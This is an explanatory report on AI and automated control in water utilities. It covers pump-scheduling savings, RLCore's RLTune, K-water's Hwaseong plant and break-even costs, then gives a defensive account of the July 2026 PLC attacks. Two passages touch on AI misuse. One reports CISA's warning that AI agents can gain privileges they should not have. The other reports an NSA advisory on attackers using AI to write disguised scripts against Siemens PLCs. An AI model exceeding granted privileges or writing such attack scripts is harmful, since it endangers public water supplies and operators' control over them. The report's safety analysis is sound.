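| Utility | People served | Pumps | Reservoirs | Reduction in energy cost | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Bay Municipal Utility District, California | 660,000 | 66 | 28 | 13% | $400,000 |
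| Eastern Municipal Water District, California | 570,000 | 84 | 25 | 12.5% | $250,000 |
| Washington Suburban Sanitary Commission, Maryland | 1.6 million | 81 | 57 | 11% | $800,000 |
| WaterOne, Kansas | 375,000 | 62 | 26 | 20% | $800,000 |

These are a vendor's figures, and changes in rainfall, demand or tariffs could account for part of the savings. Still, five large utilities with different networks all reported savings of at least 10 percent. *Greenhouse Gas Reduction as an Additional Benefit of Optimal Pump Scheduling*, a conference abstract on the same software, reports that running pumps closer to their most efficient points produced gains of 6 to 11 percent.

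The product sometimes set pump schedules without a person deciding. A product sheet from Suez (2015) advertises "fully automatic operations 24/7," so utilities could buy such software years before the recent work on reinforcement learning.

In 2021, Good and colleagues ran a more detailed pilot of advisory software at the Moulton Niguel Water District, which serves about 170,000 people in Southern California. Their program, WaterWatch, combines a hydraulic model, machine learning and an optimizer. Because of the pandemic, operators used it remotely as a simulator to explore different ways of running the system, and it never controlled the pumps.

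Operators used WaterWatch 31 times, averaging about an hour and a half each time. Adjusted for the month, the hour and estimated water sales, energy demand was 4.03 percent lower in the five days after a session than in the ten days before it. Over the year, the savings came to 57.8 megawatt-hours, worth roughly $12,000 at 20 cents per kWh. Good and colleagues estimate that weekly sessions would have saved 312 megawatt-hours and taken about 80 hours of an operator's time.

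The 4 percent saving is uncertain. Operators chose when to use the program, and they may have had time for it in weeks when the system was already easy to run. Sessions were often close together, so some days counted as both before one session and after another. Good and colleagues chose the five-day period partly because a longer one made the effect statistically insignificant. Even if the saving was real, it came from what operators learned, and the pilot did not test the effect of following the program's schedules.

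Advice can save more when it targets the demand charge. At the Cucamonga Valley Water District, also in Southern California, software helped operators avoid running too many pumps at once. This cut demand charges by 41 percent, or more than $140,000, according to the California Energy Commission (2021). Operators can also reduce demand without machine learning. In a field test described by the California Energy Commission (2023), station operators cut one pump's power demand by about 30 percent for up to four hours without affecting customers.

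Reinforcement learning does not yet have a comparable record in pumping. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes pumping as one of the best uses for a new commercial product. For one customer with a power bill of about $250,000 a month, the vendor's simulation predicts savings of 15 to 20 percent, though the vendor says it would be happy with 5 percent.

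### New pumps and new software

Some of the most striking savings come from programs that also replaced the pumps. World Pumps' *Scottish Water reduces energy consumption and greenhouse gas emissions with Xylem technology* reports that Scottish Water cut energy use by up to 60 percent after installing efficient pumps and digital monitoring at 200 pumping stations. An earlier trial at two sites cut it by 40 percent.

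New pumps alone could produce a saving of that size. Replacing a worn pump that is 45 percent efficient with one that is 75 percent efficient cuts the power for the same lift by 40 percent, even if the new pump runs on the old float switch. Scottish Water's published figures do not separate the pumps' savings from the software's. To find the software's share, a utility could install the pumps first, measure their energy use for a year, and then turn on the software at half the stations.

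The utility in Trier, Germany, is adding AI control to a drinking water network that uses about 1.5 million kWh a year, according to Xylem. It has also installed solar panels and a turbine that generates power from flowing water, so here too a lower electricity bill would not show how much the AI contributed.

### Sewer pumps and storage

Scottish Water's project mainly concerned wastewater, where pump scheduling can save less money. A drinking water tank may hold many hours of supply, but the pit at a sewage lift station is usually small. If it has 5,000 gallons of working space and sewage arrives at 200 gallons a minute, the pump can wait only 25 minutes, which is too short to avoid high evening electricity prices. A mistake can also send sewage into a street or stream.

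Monitoring can still save a lot of labor. Scottish Water replaced weekly visits to its stations with monthly inspections and avoided more than 400,000 miles of driving. With fewer visits, staff rely on the remote link to learn about a failed pump.

Scheduling is more useful where a utility has large tunnels or tanks for storm flow, as in the Cincinnati system. The aim there is to prevent overflows more than to save on electricity. A program has to set how much space to keep empty in case it rains, so an accurate weather forecast matters more than the electricity tariff.

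### Why a small system has less to gain

The size of the tank limits how much pumping a small town can move to cheaper hours. In the town with the 10,000-gallon-per-foot tank, the 6 feet between the pump's start and stop levels hold 60,000 gallons, enough to supply the town for 3 hours and 20 minutes. If electricity is expensive from 4 to 9 p.m., the town needs 90,000 gallons in that time and must pump at least a third of it at the high price. With the same lift, efficiency and price difference as in the earlier example, moving the other 60,000 gallons saves about $7 a day, or $2,700 a year. A time switch that fills the tank before 4 p.m. would achieve the same saving without a forecast or a learned model.

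With a single pump, software can only choose when the pump runs. It cannot save energy by selecting a more efficient combination of pumps, and changing the schedule saves no money if the electricity price is the same all day.

Some tariffs also exclude small users. In 2021, Southern California Edison had programs that paid customers to cut their power use on request. One required a demand of at least 200 kW, and another, for pumping, required at least 37 kW or 50 horsepower. A pump that supplies 170 people by running five hours a day might draw only 3 kW.

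Judging by the savings at large utilities, such a village could expect to save little. El Paso and Derceto's four customers saved between about 45 cents and $2.15 per person per year. At those rates, a system serving 170 people would save between $75 and $365 a year, before paying for software, sensors or someone to check the results.

Large utilities, which serve most customers, therefore have the strongest reason to let software run their pumps. Their pumps also matter to the power grid. Good and colleagues estimate that water distribution uses at least 1.2 percent of California's electricity and could reduce the state's peak demand by up to 321 megawatts. A program would have to control pumps at hundreds of separately run systems to command all of that load.

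## What it takes to let software run a plant

Before software can run a pump or a chemical feeder, somebody has to install it at the plant, and most of the work is ordinary engineering. At a hypothetical river plant serving 50,000 people, the manager wants a program to set the coagulant dose. The plant already has SCADA and a PLC that drives the chemical pump, and the operators revise the dose once a day.

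### From sensors to setpoints

The program needs continuous readings of the raw water's turbidity, pH, temperature and flow, and of the turbidity after settling. The meters that federal rules require at the filters are too far downstream to help much, so the utility has to buy others and pay someone to clean and calibrate them. K-water, South Korea's state-owned water company, has done this on a large scale. Its training slides, *Devising HRD for Digital Transformation In Waterworks* (2024), list the construction work as extending remote control, improving the network, adding instruments and managing data better. A utility may need to do all four before a model is useful.

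The program also needs past plant data to learn from. K-water requires one to three years of it (Shin, 2025, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*), and the startup RLCore usually uses a year or two. A plant with new meters may therefore have to wait through a winter and a storm season before anyone can fit a model.

The next job is to connect the program to the controllers. RLCore's product uses OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging data between control equipment from different makers. An engineer has to match every signal with the right instrument and unit. If a reading in gallons per minute were labeled as liters per second, the program would overstate the flow by a factor of almost 16.

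At this stage the connection can be read-only. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published the main government guidance on the subject, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It recommends pushing data out of the control network so that the AI system has no standing access into that network.

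Engineers then fit the model to the site. This step takes six months for K-water's system, according to *參加2024年亞洲自來水事業人力資源網絡會議及參訪韓國首爾自來水博物館與纛島阿利水淨水中心* (蔡, 李 and colleagues, 2025), a report on their visit to it for Taiwan Water Corporation. K-water's software sorts incoming water into ten types and has separate models for conditions such as heavy rain and algae.

CISA advises testing on dedicated equipment first, then on a realistic copy of the control system with real controllers attached, and only then at the plant. A Korean research institute builds a similar check into daily operation. Its seven models predict the coagulant dose every hour, and a virtual plant tests each prediction before the real plant uses it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*.

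The utility can now run the program in advisory mode, which displays its recommended dose beside the operator's own. Weeks of agreement between the two in calm weather are weak evidence that the program works, because repeating the previous day's dose would have been nearly right too. Storms are a better test, as are the occasions when an operator rejected the advice. K-water's software also recommended settings before it controlled anything, and the company's plant at Hwaseong went through a year of trial operation.

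Finally, an engineer gives the program permission to write one number, the dose setpoint, and sets limits on that number in the PLC. The limits might keep the setpoint between 15 and 40 mg/L and allow it to change by no more than 2 mg/L in 15 minutes.

### What can override the model

A hard-wired interlock is an electrical circuit that blocks an action regardless of what the software commands. It might cut power to the chemical pump whenever the water stops flowing. The circuit contains no program, so nobody can change it over a network.

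Limits in the PLC cost less and are easier to adjust. If the model sends a dose of 60 mg/L, the PLC applies its limit of 40 mg/L. But anyone who can edit the PLC's program can raise that limit, so the model's account should be able to write only the setpoint. Limits also don't prevent a wrong dose inside the permitted range, and they can block a right one outside it. The simulated Decatur storm required about 117 mg/L, nearly three times this plant's limit.

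The PLC can also stop using the model. CISA recommends a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual operation, with set thresholds for triggering it. In a simple version, the PLC goes back to dosing in proportion to flow and sounds an alarm if ten minutes pass without a new value from the program. This timer catches only a crashed program. It takes an alarm with its own sensor to catch a wrong value from a program that is still running.

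The licensed operator can switch the feeder to Hand or type in a different dose. This protection is weaker when the software acts every few minutes. In nonbinding guidance, CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. It advises utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and considers large language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions. It also suggests logging the AI's actions under a separate identity so that investigators can distinguish them from an operator's.

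The regulator is the slowest check. Federal rules set the turbidity and chlorine levels a plant must meet but leave the coagulant dose to the utility, so a state inspector may learn of a bad setpoint only from the records. CISA notes that AI decisions can be hard to audit and that international AI standards mostly concern office computing. That focus on office computing may change with ISO 25288, an international standard for AI treatment plants. K-water has led work on the standard, which has reached the final approval stage, according to *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from the infrastructure certification program Blue Dot Network.

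### RLCore's layer on top of existing controls

In June 2026 RLCore launched RLTune, a reinforcement learning program that runs on top of a plant's existing controls. It can adjust chemical doses, pumps and blowers by itself. Martha White, the company's chief technology officer, told WaterWorld that operators don't have time to change a dosing rate every five minutes and compared the software to an intern who does only that.

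Unlike most of the reinforcement learning programs described earlier, RLTune trains without a simulated plant. It starts from past records and keeps learning from the live process, within limits that operators set and can widen as they come to trust it. Much of its safety therefore depends on how well the operators choose those limits.

Operators can override RLTune at any time, and they sometimes know things it cannot measure. Chief executive Ganesh Rao gives the example of a football game that will raise the load on the plant. Rao also says the world is not ready for a fully autonomous AI algorithm, although the company stresses in its press release that RLTune takes actions as well as recommending them.

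RLCore used a simulation to predict savings of 15 to 20 percent for the customer with a power bill of about $250,000 a month. Rao expected measured data within two months of the interview. In its press release, RLCore reports that live deployments improved chemical and energy consumption by 15 to 25 percent, but it does not name the plants or explain how it compared them. It also reports a "95% increase in response time," which would literally mean that the plants became slower to respond.

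Two customers support the claim. Shelley Terry, who manages infrastructure in the small Canadian town of Drayton Valley, says that chemical use is down and operators have more time for other work. An executive at the utility EPCOR says RLCore contributed to savings at a wastewater plant. Neither gives a number, so the 5 percent that Rao said would satisfy the company is a safer planning figure than 15 or 25.

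### K-water's plant at Hwaseong

The best-documented case of a plant run largely by software is K-water's drinking water plant in Hwaseong, near Seoul. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025) gives its capacity as 260,000 cubic meters a day, enough for several hundred thousand people. 蔡 and colleagues give 438,000, which includes an earlier phase. K-water developed automatic chemical dosing there in 2019 and 2020 and ran a pilot of the full system from January 2021 to April 2022.

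The software analyzes plant data every one to five minutes. Shin's slides list the settings it controls:

| Process | What the software sets | Main information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Opening of the inlet valves | Flow in and out, level in the treated-water tank |
| Coagulation | Coagulant dose | Raw-water flow, turbidity, conductivity and temperature; settled turbidity |
| Mixing | Speed of the stirring paddles | Water temperature, mixing intensity |
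| Disinfection | Chlorine dose | Remaining chlorine, temperature |
| Settling | Schedule for removing sludge | Raw-water flow and turbidity, chemical dose |
| Sand and carbon filters | Which filters run, and when | Water levels, flow, electricity tariff |
| Ozone treatment | Ozone dose | Remaining ozone, contact time |

The system also schedules pumps to supply the necessary pressure with as little power as possible. Leaders of the American Water Works Association visited in November 2025, and the association likewise described AI as running the major treatment processes (AWWA 2025).

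None of these actions needs approval while water quality stays within a set range. Outside that range, the software alerts the staff on duty, who adjust the process until the water returns to it. 蔡 and colleagues learned this from K-water staff. They also learned that the raw water is mostly below 50 NTU and rises above 100 NTU about five times a year. The software therefore has full control mainly when the water is easy to treat. The Taiwanese engineers attribute some of the success of automatic dosing to Korea having relatively clear rivers and fewer typhoons than Taiwan.

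Blue Dot Network's certification page, by contrast, claims that the system ends reliance on manual intervention in crises such as heavy rain. The Taiwanese account is more believable because it describes a specific handover procedure, which K-water gave in answer to questions from engineers at other utilities. The certification page promotes the project.

People also still work at the plant. Visitors from Tokyo recorded 25 employees, with two shifts and teams of four. *K-water AI-first Strategy* (Park, 2025) lists unmanned operation among the things K-water plans to expand step by step, so the company does not treat it as finished.

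The plant depends on about 25,000 monitoring devices, and 蔡 and colleagues wondered how many would be working at any time. A small utility could not copy this arrangement by buying the software alone.

Published savings vary widely. Shin reports a 4 percent cut in chemicals from the development stage, and a K-water presentation by Kim (2024) gives 4 percent for chemicals and 5 percent for energy. Blue Dot Network gives 14 percent for chemicals, 10 percent for power and a 78 percent gain in labor efficiency. *K-Water* (2024), a profile on an industrial engineering blog, gives 19 percent for chemicals, 10 percent for power and 42 percent for labor. The figures may cover different years or use different baselines. None includes a controlled comparison, so Hwaseong is much better evidence that software can run a plant than of how much money it saves.

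The program spread quickly because one company, K-water, owned the plants. It had installed the system at 43 of them by 2024. *마키나락스, 수돗물 생산 현장에 생성형 AI 심는다* (이, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the software company MakinaRocks was preparing to add generative AI to the autonomous control systems of 44 plants, on a closed network. Korean cities that run their own waterworks have moved separately. Daejeon planned to fully operate AI coagulant dosing at one plant from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*, and Busan expects to complete an AI plant in 2029. An American supplier would have to deal with separately run utilities like these almost everywhere.

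### How large a plant has to be

A system pays for itself when it saves more each year than it costs. If it costs *C* a year and saves a share *s* of the yearly bill for chemicals and power, that bill must exceed *C*/*s*. For a system that costs $60,000 a year and saves 15 percent, the bill must exceed $60,000 ÷ 0.15 = $400,000. If the system saves 5 percent, as Busan expects, the bill must exceed $1.2 million.

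Those prices are illustrative, but actual figures are available for two Korean projects. K-water spent $31.9 million, or about $750,000 per plant, on extending its system from the pilot to the other plants. A wastewater plant in Yongin is to receive sensors, controls and software worth about 2 billion won ($1.4 million), according to Asia Business Daily's *Yongin City to Boost Wastewater Treatment Efficiency with AI and Digital Twin*. The city hopes to cut energy use by 10 to 15 percent and save about 600 million won a year. The table spreads both costs over ten years and excludes interest and maintenance, so the true thresholds are higher.

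| Case | Cost per year | Share saved | Bill needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $60,000 | 15% | $400,000 |
| Illustration with a smaller saving | $60,000 | 5% | $1.2 million |
| K-water, higher savings from Blue Dot Network | $75,000 | 12% | $625,000 |
| K-water, lower savings from Kim | $75,000 | 4.5% | $1.7 million |
| Yongin, energy only | $144,000 | 10–15% | $1.0–1.4 million |

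The K-water rows assume that a plant spends equal amounts on chemicals and power. The K-water price also includes cameras and vibration sensors, which a utility interested only in dosing could leave out.

RLCore's customer is far above all of these thresholds. It spends $3 million a year on power, so a $60,000 system would pay for itself by saving 2 percent. Saving 5 percent would be worth $150,000 a year, and the simulated 15 to 20 percent would be worth $450,000 to $600,000. RLCore's announcement does not include a price, so the customer's margin is unknown.

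The pump-scheduling savings at El Paso and Derceto's four customers imply energy bills of roughly $3.50 to $12.50 per person per year. At those rates, a utility with a $400,000 bill would serve between 32,000 and 114,000 people. The figures are more than ten years old and leave out chemicals. If the full bill per person, including chemicals, is now twice as high, the range falls to between 16,000 and 57,000.

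Even a threshold of 10,000 people would rule out 91 percent of American community water systems, though these serve only about 16 percent of customers.

Labor savings can affect whether automation is worth its cost. K-water estimates that its system saves $3.15 million a year on inspections across the 43 plants, nearly as much as the $3.38 million it saves on chemicals and electricity. Without the inspection savings, the average plant would save about $79,000 a year, barely more than the installation's yearly cost of $75,000.

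Suppose the $60,000 system also saved a town 20 operator hours a week at $40 an hour, or $41,600 a year. Savings on chemicals and power would then have to cover only the remaining $18,400, and a chemical and power bill of $123,000 would be large enough for that. At $12.50 per person, that is the bill for a town of about 10,000. The town would still need a licensed operator and, like the small Brazilian plant, could come to depend on the software.

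### What could lower the threshold

A very small system can justify only a very low price for automation. The average system serving 501 to 3,300 people has 1,440 customers. At $12.50 per customer, its energy bill is $18,000 a year, so a 15 percent saving would justify paying at most $2,700 a year for everything, including sensor calibration.

Shared cloud services could spread the cost of computers and specialists over hundreds of utilities, but CISA warns that putting AI into cloud-based SCADA can add security risks and delays. It prefers connections that only carry data outward. With such a connection, a utility can receive advice on a separate screen, but the cloud program cannot change a setpoint. For closed-loop control, the utility has to allow an inward connection or buy a computer for the site. RLCore keeps its software and data on site, which avoids the inward connection but leaves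 each customer with equipment to maintain.

Packaged plants are more promising. A manufacturer that sells a hundred identical treatment units, each with the same tanks, sensors and PLC program, can do most of the engineering once. The water still differs from site to site, so someone has to check the model at each one.

K-water already sells its system abroad. In October 2026 it signed a contract for a plant in Hanoi, its second in Vietnam (주, 2026, *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입*). For an earlier overseas project, Shin lists the chemical dosing and video modules at $290,000. Spread over ten years, that is $29,000 a year, which savings of 15 percent would cover if the annual bill were only about $193,000.

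A utility may also get AI in equipment it would have bought anyway. CISA reports that some control devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. It expects that such devices will increasingly be able to design and modify controls on their own. A town replacing a worn-out controller could then acquire AI without ever calculating whether it would break even. CISA advises buyers to insist on being able to turn these features off.

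Contract operators can combine the energy bills of many small systems, but the total is often still modest. Mogollon Water Management runs 11 systems in Arizona, the largest with about 1,100 connections. Even if all 11 were that large, with three people per connection, they would serve about 36,000 people and spend at most $454,000 a year on energy at the rates above. Cutting that by 15 percent would save $68,000, just enough to equip one site at $60,000, and the contractor would have 11 to equip. Saving the time of shared staff is probably the better reason for a contractor to automate, since each avoided trip to a remote pump house saves hours of driving.

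General AI agents could lower the cost of engineering, which is the hardest part of a project's cost to estimate. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* gives no typical price for an AI project because each one is custom-built. Much of the custom work, such as matching signals, cleaning old records, revising PLC programs and fitting the model, is done at a computer, and an agent could do it with far less of an engineer's time.

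Suppose $35,000 of the $60,000 yearly cost pays for engineering and support, and the other $25,000 for instruments, computers and site visits. If agents cut the cost of engineering and support by 80 percent, the system would cost $32,000 a year, and the bill needed to break even would fall from $400,000 to about $213,000. Even if engineering and support were free, the bill would still need to be about $167,000. An agent cannot install a turbidity meter or clean a probe, so a plant without sensors would still be expensive to automate.

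The agent would also need more access than the model it installs. The model may write a dose only between two limits, but the agent that programs those limits must be able to change them. CISA (2026) and its partners warned that AI agents can gain privileges they should not have and make it unclear who is accountable for an action. Snow (2026), writing for WaterISAC, relayed the advice that utilities limit agents' privileges and monitor the agents closely. At a small utility, that means paying someone who understands PLC programs to review the agent's changes, which adds back part of the cost the agent removed.

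## Equipment, contractors and connections that separate utilities share

A town that owns its water system usually buys its programmable logic controllers (PLCs) from a large manufacturer and hires an outside firm to install them. Its neighbors may have bought the same model and hired the same firm. The towns still have separate pipes, boards and budgets, but a single mistake or method of attack can affect all of them. This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when intruders attacked PLCs at water systems in at least 12 states.

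### How separate utilities come to share a weakness

The simplest link between separate utilities is the PLC, a general-purpose device that a factory, a fuel depot or a water plant can program for its own needs. The same few manufacturers therefore supply many industries. In *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026), Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, said he knew of victims of the July attacks outside the water sector, where operators tend to rely on the same technology.

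All units of a device model share any software flaw and any factory-set password. Some old devices have no fix for their flaws. Where a fix exists, it can take a long time because the manufacturer has to certify it and the utility may have to take the plant offline to install it.

In 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, took advantage of this. It compromised at least 75 devices in a campaign against PLCs from one manufacturer, Unitronics. The figure comes from *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI and six other federal bodies.

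A second link is the integrator, a contractor that designs, installs and often maintains the control systems of many utilities. Once an integrator has designed the PLC program and network for one pump house, it can save time by giving the next town nearly the same ones. This usually benefits the towns, since the second job costs less and the design already works. But if the first design left the PLC open to the internet, the later ones probably do too. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* lists integrators, managed service providers (firms that look after customers' computer systems) and manufacturers' default settings among the sources of such errors. Towns with different brands of PLC can therefore share a weakness.

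Pump houses and water towers are often far from the utility's office, and a cellular modem is a cheap way to connect them. If the modem passes outside traffic straight to the PLC, strangers can try to connect to it. In an alert on July 30, CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors or integrators may have installed modems that the utility never documented and that routine security scans do not cover. A manager may then believe that the PLCs are isolated when they are not. Fewer than a third of respondents to the sector's 2021 survey had identified all their networked operational technology.

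Some operators avoid the problem by staying disconnected. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had left such technology out of his own system because keeping it updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise.

Sharing a remote-access or cloud service can link utilities more closely than using the same PLC model. An attacker who takes over a provider's service may be able to reach all of its customers through connections they trust, whereas one who knows a weakness in a PLC still has to reach each device separately, and some owners will have protected theirs. Neither of the federal notices from July 30 describes an attack carried out by taking over a provider's service.

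Sharing also helps defenders, because a manufacturer or integrator that finds a flaw can correct it for every customer. If 100 towns had unrelated systems, each would need its own expert. Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official who organizes volunteers to help rural utilities, plans to distribute some of that help through managed service providers.

### One hundred towns with the same risk

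Suppose 100 towns each face a 2 percent chance in a given year that an attack will disable their controls. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.02 = 2, whether or not the towns share equipment, contractors or connections. Sharing them affects how the failures cluster.

If the risks are independent, the chance that exactly *k* towns fail is

*P*(*k*) = C(100, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(100 − *k*)

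where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* towns out of 100. At least one town fails in 87 percent of years, but ten or more fail together only about once in 29,000 years. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.02¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰.

At the other extreme, all 100 towns depend on one design, so an attack that works on one town works on all of them. Every town fails in 2 percent of years, and none fail in the rest. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which five integrators each serve 20 towns and each integrator's design has its own 2 percent chance of failing.

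| Arrangement | Expected failures | Chance that no town fails | Chance that at least 20 fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 2 | 13% | Less than 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 10¹⁷⁰ |
| Five integrators, 20 towns each | 2 | 90% | 9.6% | About 3 in a billion |
| One shared design | 2 | 98% | 2% | 2% |

A town's own risk is 2 percent in every row, so a council that considers only that risk has little reason to pay extra for a different integrator. The state has more reason to care, because outages last longer when many towns fail at once. An integrator that can restore ten towns a day would fix two on the first day, but if 100 failed together, the last would wait until the tenth day.

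Real utilities fall between these extremes. Two towns may use the same PLC, but one may have changed the password or put the device behind a secure gateway. Counting the utilities that share a PLC model or an integrator would therefore overstate how many a single attack could disable.

### The attacks of July 2026

Between July 26 and 28, several Minnesota communities announced problems at their water plants. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator arrived one Monday to find that the treatment plant's pump was not working. Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. Towns in other states soon reported similar problems.

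The main federal account of the intrusions is the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued on July 30. The intruders reached PLCs that were open to the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords. A control center uses the address to find a PLC, so changing it cut the connection, and changing the password locked out the staff who would have restored it. As of July 30, the FBI had seen this pattern only on two older Rockwell Automation series, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400.

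At least one organization also found changes to the PLC programs at several of its sites. Such changes are potentially worse than a lockout, which staff notice quickly because the screen stops updating. A PLC with an altered program may keep sending data to the control center while it runs the equipment wrongly.

The harm depended on what each PLC did and whether staff could run the equipment by hand. Utilities told the FBI about flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It also found that the attackers were targeting utilities of all sizes.

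The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, mapped the publicly reported attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces its counts:

| State | Reported attacks |
|---|---|
| Minnesota | 36 |
| Michigan | 9 |
| Georgia | 3 |
| New Jersey | 2 |
| Alabama, Arkansas, Oregon, South Dakota and Utah | 1 each |
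| Total | 55 |

CSIS rated one attack, in Georgia, medium in severity and all the others low or medium-low. The Georgia attackers locked out operators and shut down a pump station, and the water pressure fell. McLaughlin describes a pump station failure in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, that led officials to issue a brief boil-water advisory.

Other counts differ because some are of water systems in one state and others are of states. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* reported in the first week that the activity had affected technology at more than 30 community systems in Minnesota. The FBI had reports from at least seven states by July 30, and officials cited at least a dozen by August 10, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026).

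In late August CISA gave the first national figure, "over 100 internet-exposed systems" targeted during July. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes the statement, which says the usual target was a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem. Some headlines turned the 100 systems into 100 utilities, but one utility can own several exposed systems. The count includes targeted systems that may not have lost control of anything, but it would miss utilities that never noticed an intrusion. Even if the 100 systems all belonged to different community water systems, those would be about 0.2 percent of the national total.

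CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). That is a fair description of the national effect. But the attacks flooded equipment or property in at least one place and left towns boiling their water, so SecureWorld's description of them as largely attempts to gain access and look around is too mild.

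### Why so many of the victims were in Minnesota

Minnesota has less than 2 percent of the US population but 65 percent of the 55 attacks on the CSIS map.

The FBI and EPA offer a possible reason, although they do not apply it to Minnesota by name. They found that third parties had provided several victims with similar network arrangements. Where customers of the same supplier have the same vulnerable equipment and network, they wrote, attackers may get "the opportunity to multiply successes." Braham's mayor, Nate George, similarly told McLaughlin that the attackers were after vulnerable technology and internet access points, not Braham in particular.

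Small Wars Journal suggests a political motive instead. President Trump often blames Minnesota's Democratic government for the state's problems, and the state was prominent in that year's elections, so attacks there could cause more division. Reporting may also explain part of the difference. A state that looks for more cases will probably find more, and Minnesota's technology staff were in touch with the affected towns early on.

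A shared design best explains how attackers could disrupt dozens of small systems within days using a basic method. A political motive would explain why they chose Minnesota, but not why so many towns there were vulnerable. None of these accounts identifies an integrator or supplier common to the victims, so the shared design remains unconfirmed.

### Who carried out the attacks

By late August 2026, the US government had not officially named the attackers. Most suspicion fell on Iran, which was at war with the United States. Three state officials said the methods and the lack of a ransom demand had led some analysts to tentatively blame Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A later Inquirer article says US intelligence agencies blame the Revolutionary Guard for the Minnesota campaign. An unnamed cybersecurity expert also told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the attacks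 to the Guard.

President Trump disagreed. "I think Minnesota is behind it," he told a reporter in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware. Governor Tim Walz immediately rejected the accusation.

Accounts conflict on whether anyone claimed responsibility. McLaughlin reported on August 12 that neither Iran's government nor CyberAv3ngers had done so. Nikita Shah writes in CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* that CyberAv3ngers had claimed the attacks as a warning and as retaliation. The group may have made its claim after McLaughlin's report. Even a claim would not prove who was responsible, since Shah notes that Iranian groups publicize and sometimes exaggerate their attacks to frighten people.

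The FBI's advisory formally blames Iranian-affiliated attackers for disrupting American programmable logic controllers (PLCs), but it concerns an earlier campaign that began by March 2026. The agencies last updated it on July 22, before the Minnesota attacks. In the earlier campaign, intruders altered PLC programs and the data on operators' screens. Some of their changes disabled alarms and shutdowns that should have prevented unsafe conditions.

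Shah considers the choice of PLCs a telltale sign of Iranian involvement. The earlier campaign makes this plausible, but Shah also describes the July attacks as unsophisticated, relying on default passwords, missing authentication and equipment exposed to the internet. Many other groups have the skill to do the same, so the method alone is weak evidence of who was responsible.

### AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

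On August 19, five federal agencies warned in the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write scripts for exploiting Siemens PLCs. The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Water was one of the six sectors they targeted most, along with energy, chemicals, food and agriculture, commercial facilities and critical manufacturing.

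The agencies said the attackers were studying American installations, testing their scripts and probably preparing to disrupt equipment later. The advisory does not name the attackers or link them to the July lockouts, which involved Rockwell equipment. The two could still be connected, because the FBI's July 22 update lists Siemens among the brands that Iranian-affiliated attackers had targeted, but the agencies have not established a connection. The FBI, EPA and CISA have also not said that the July attackers used AI.

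According to the NSA and its partners, AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write a working attack on industrial equipment. This could weaken the protection that utilities get from owning different brands. An attacker who once needed weeks to adapt a method from one manufacturer's programmable logic controller (PLC) to another's might now need much less time. Attackers would still have to find devices they could reach, and the agencies' main advice is to take PLCs off the internet. They also urge utilities to pass their advisory to integrators and service providers, because an owner may not know that a contractor's remote access has left a PLC exposed.

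### The breach at Micro-Comm

Micro-Comm, a small company in Olathe, Kansas, makes PLCs and monitoring software for water and wastewater utilities. On July 31 it discovered that intruders had broken into its own computers. A ransomware group called Barracuda claimed responsibility and on August 6 posted what it said were nearly 850,000 company files, about 644 gigabytes. The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*, a Reuters report, says the breach was apparently not part of the campaign against water plants.

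The evidence that the Micro-Comm breach was unrelated to the July water attacks comes mainly from the company and from Barracuda, the ransomware group. Micro-Comm told customers that the breach was "in no way related" to the water attacks in the news. Its co-owner Jim Cote said the FBI had called the breach an opportunistic attack that did not specifically target Micro-Comm. The FBI publicly confirmed only that it was in contact with the company and coordinating with other law enforcement agencies. Barracuda says it is motivated by profit and has no government sponsor. Ransomware groups usually want money, whereas the July attackers made no ransom demand.

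Cote said the files contained no customer passwords and nothing that would give access to customers' devices. An outside list of the files includes the names of local governments and a US military facility, along with product diagrams. Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne said the leak did not mean any water system was compromised, but that the information could help hackers in the long term.

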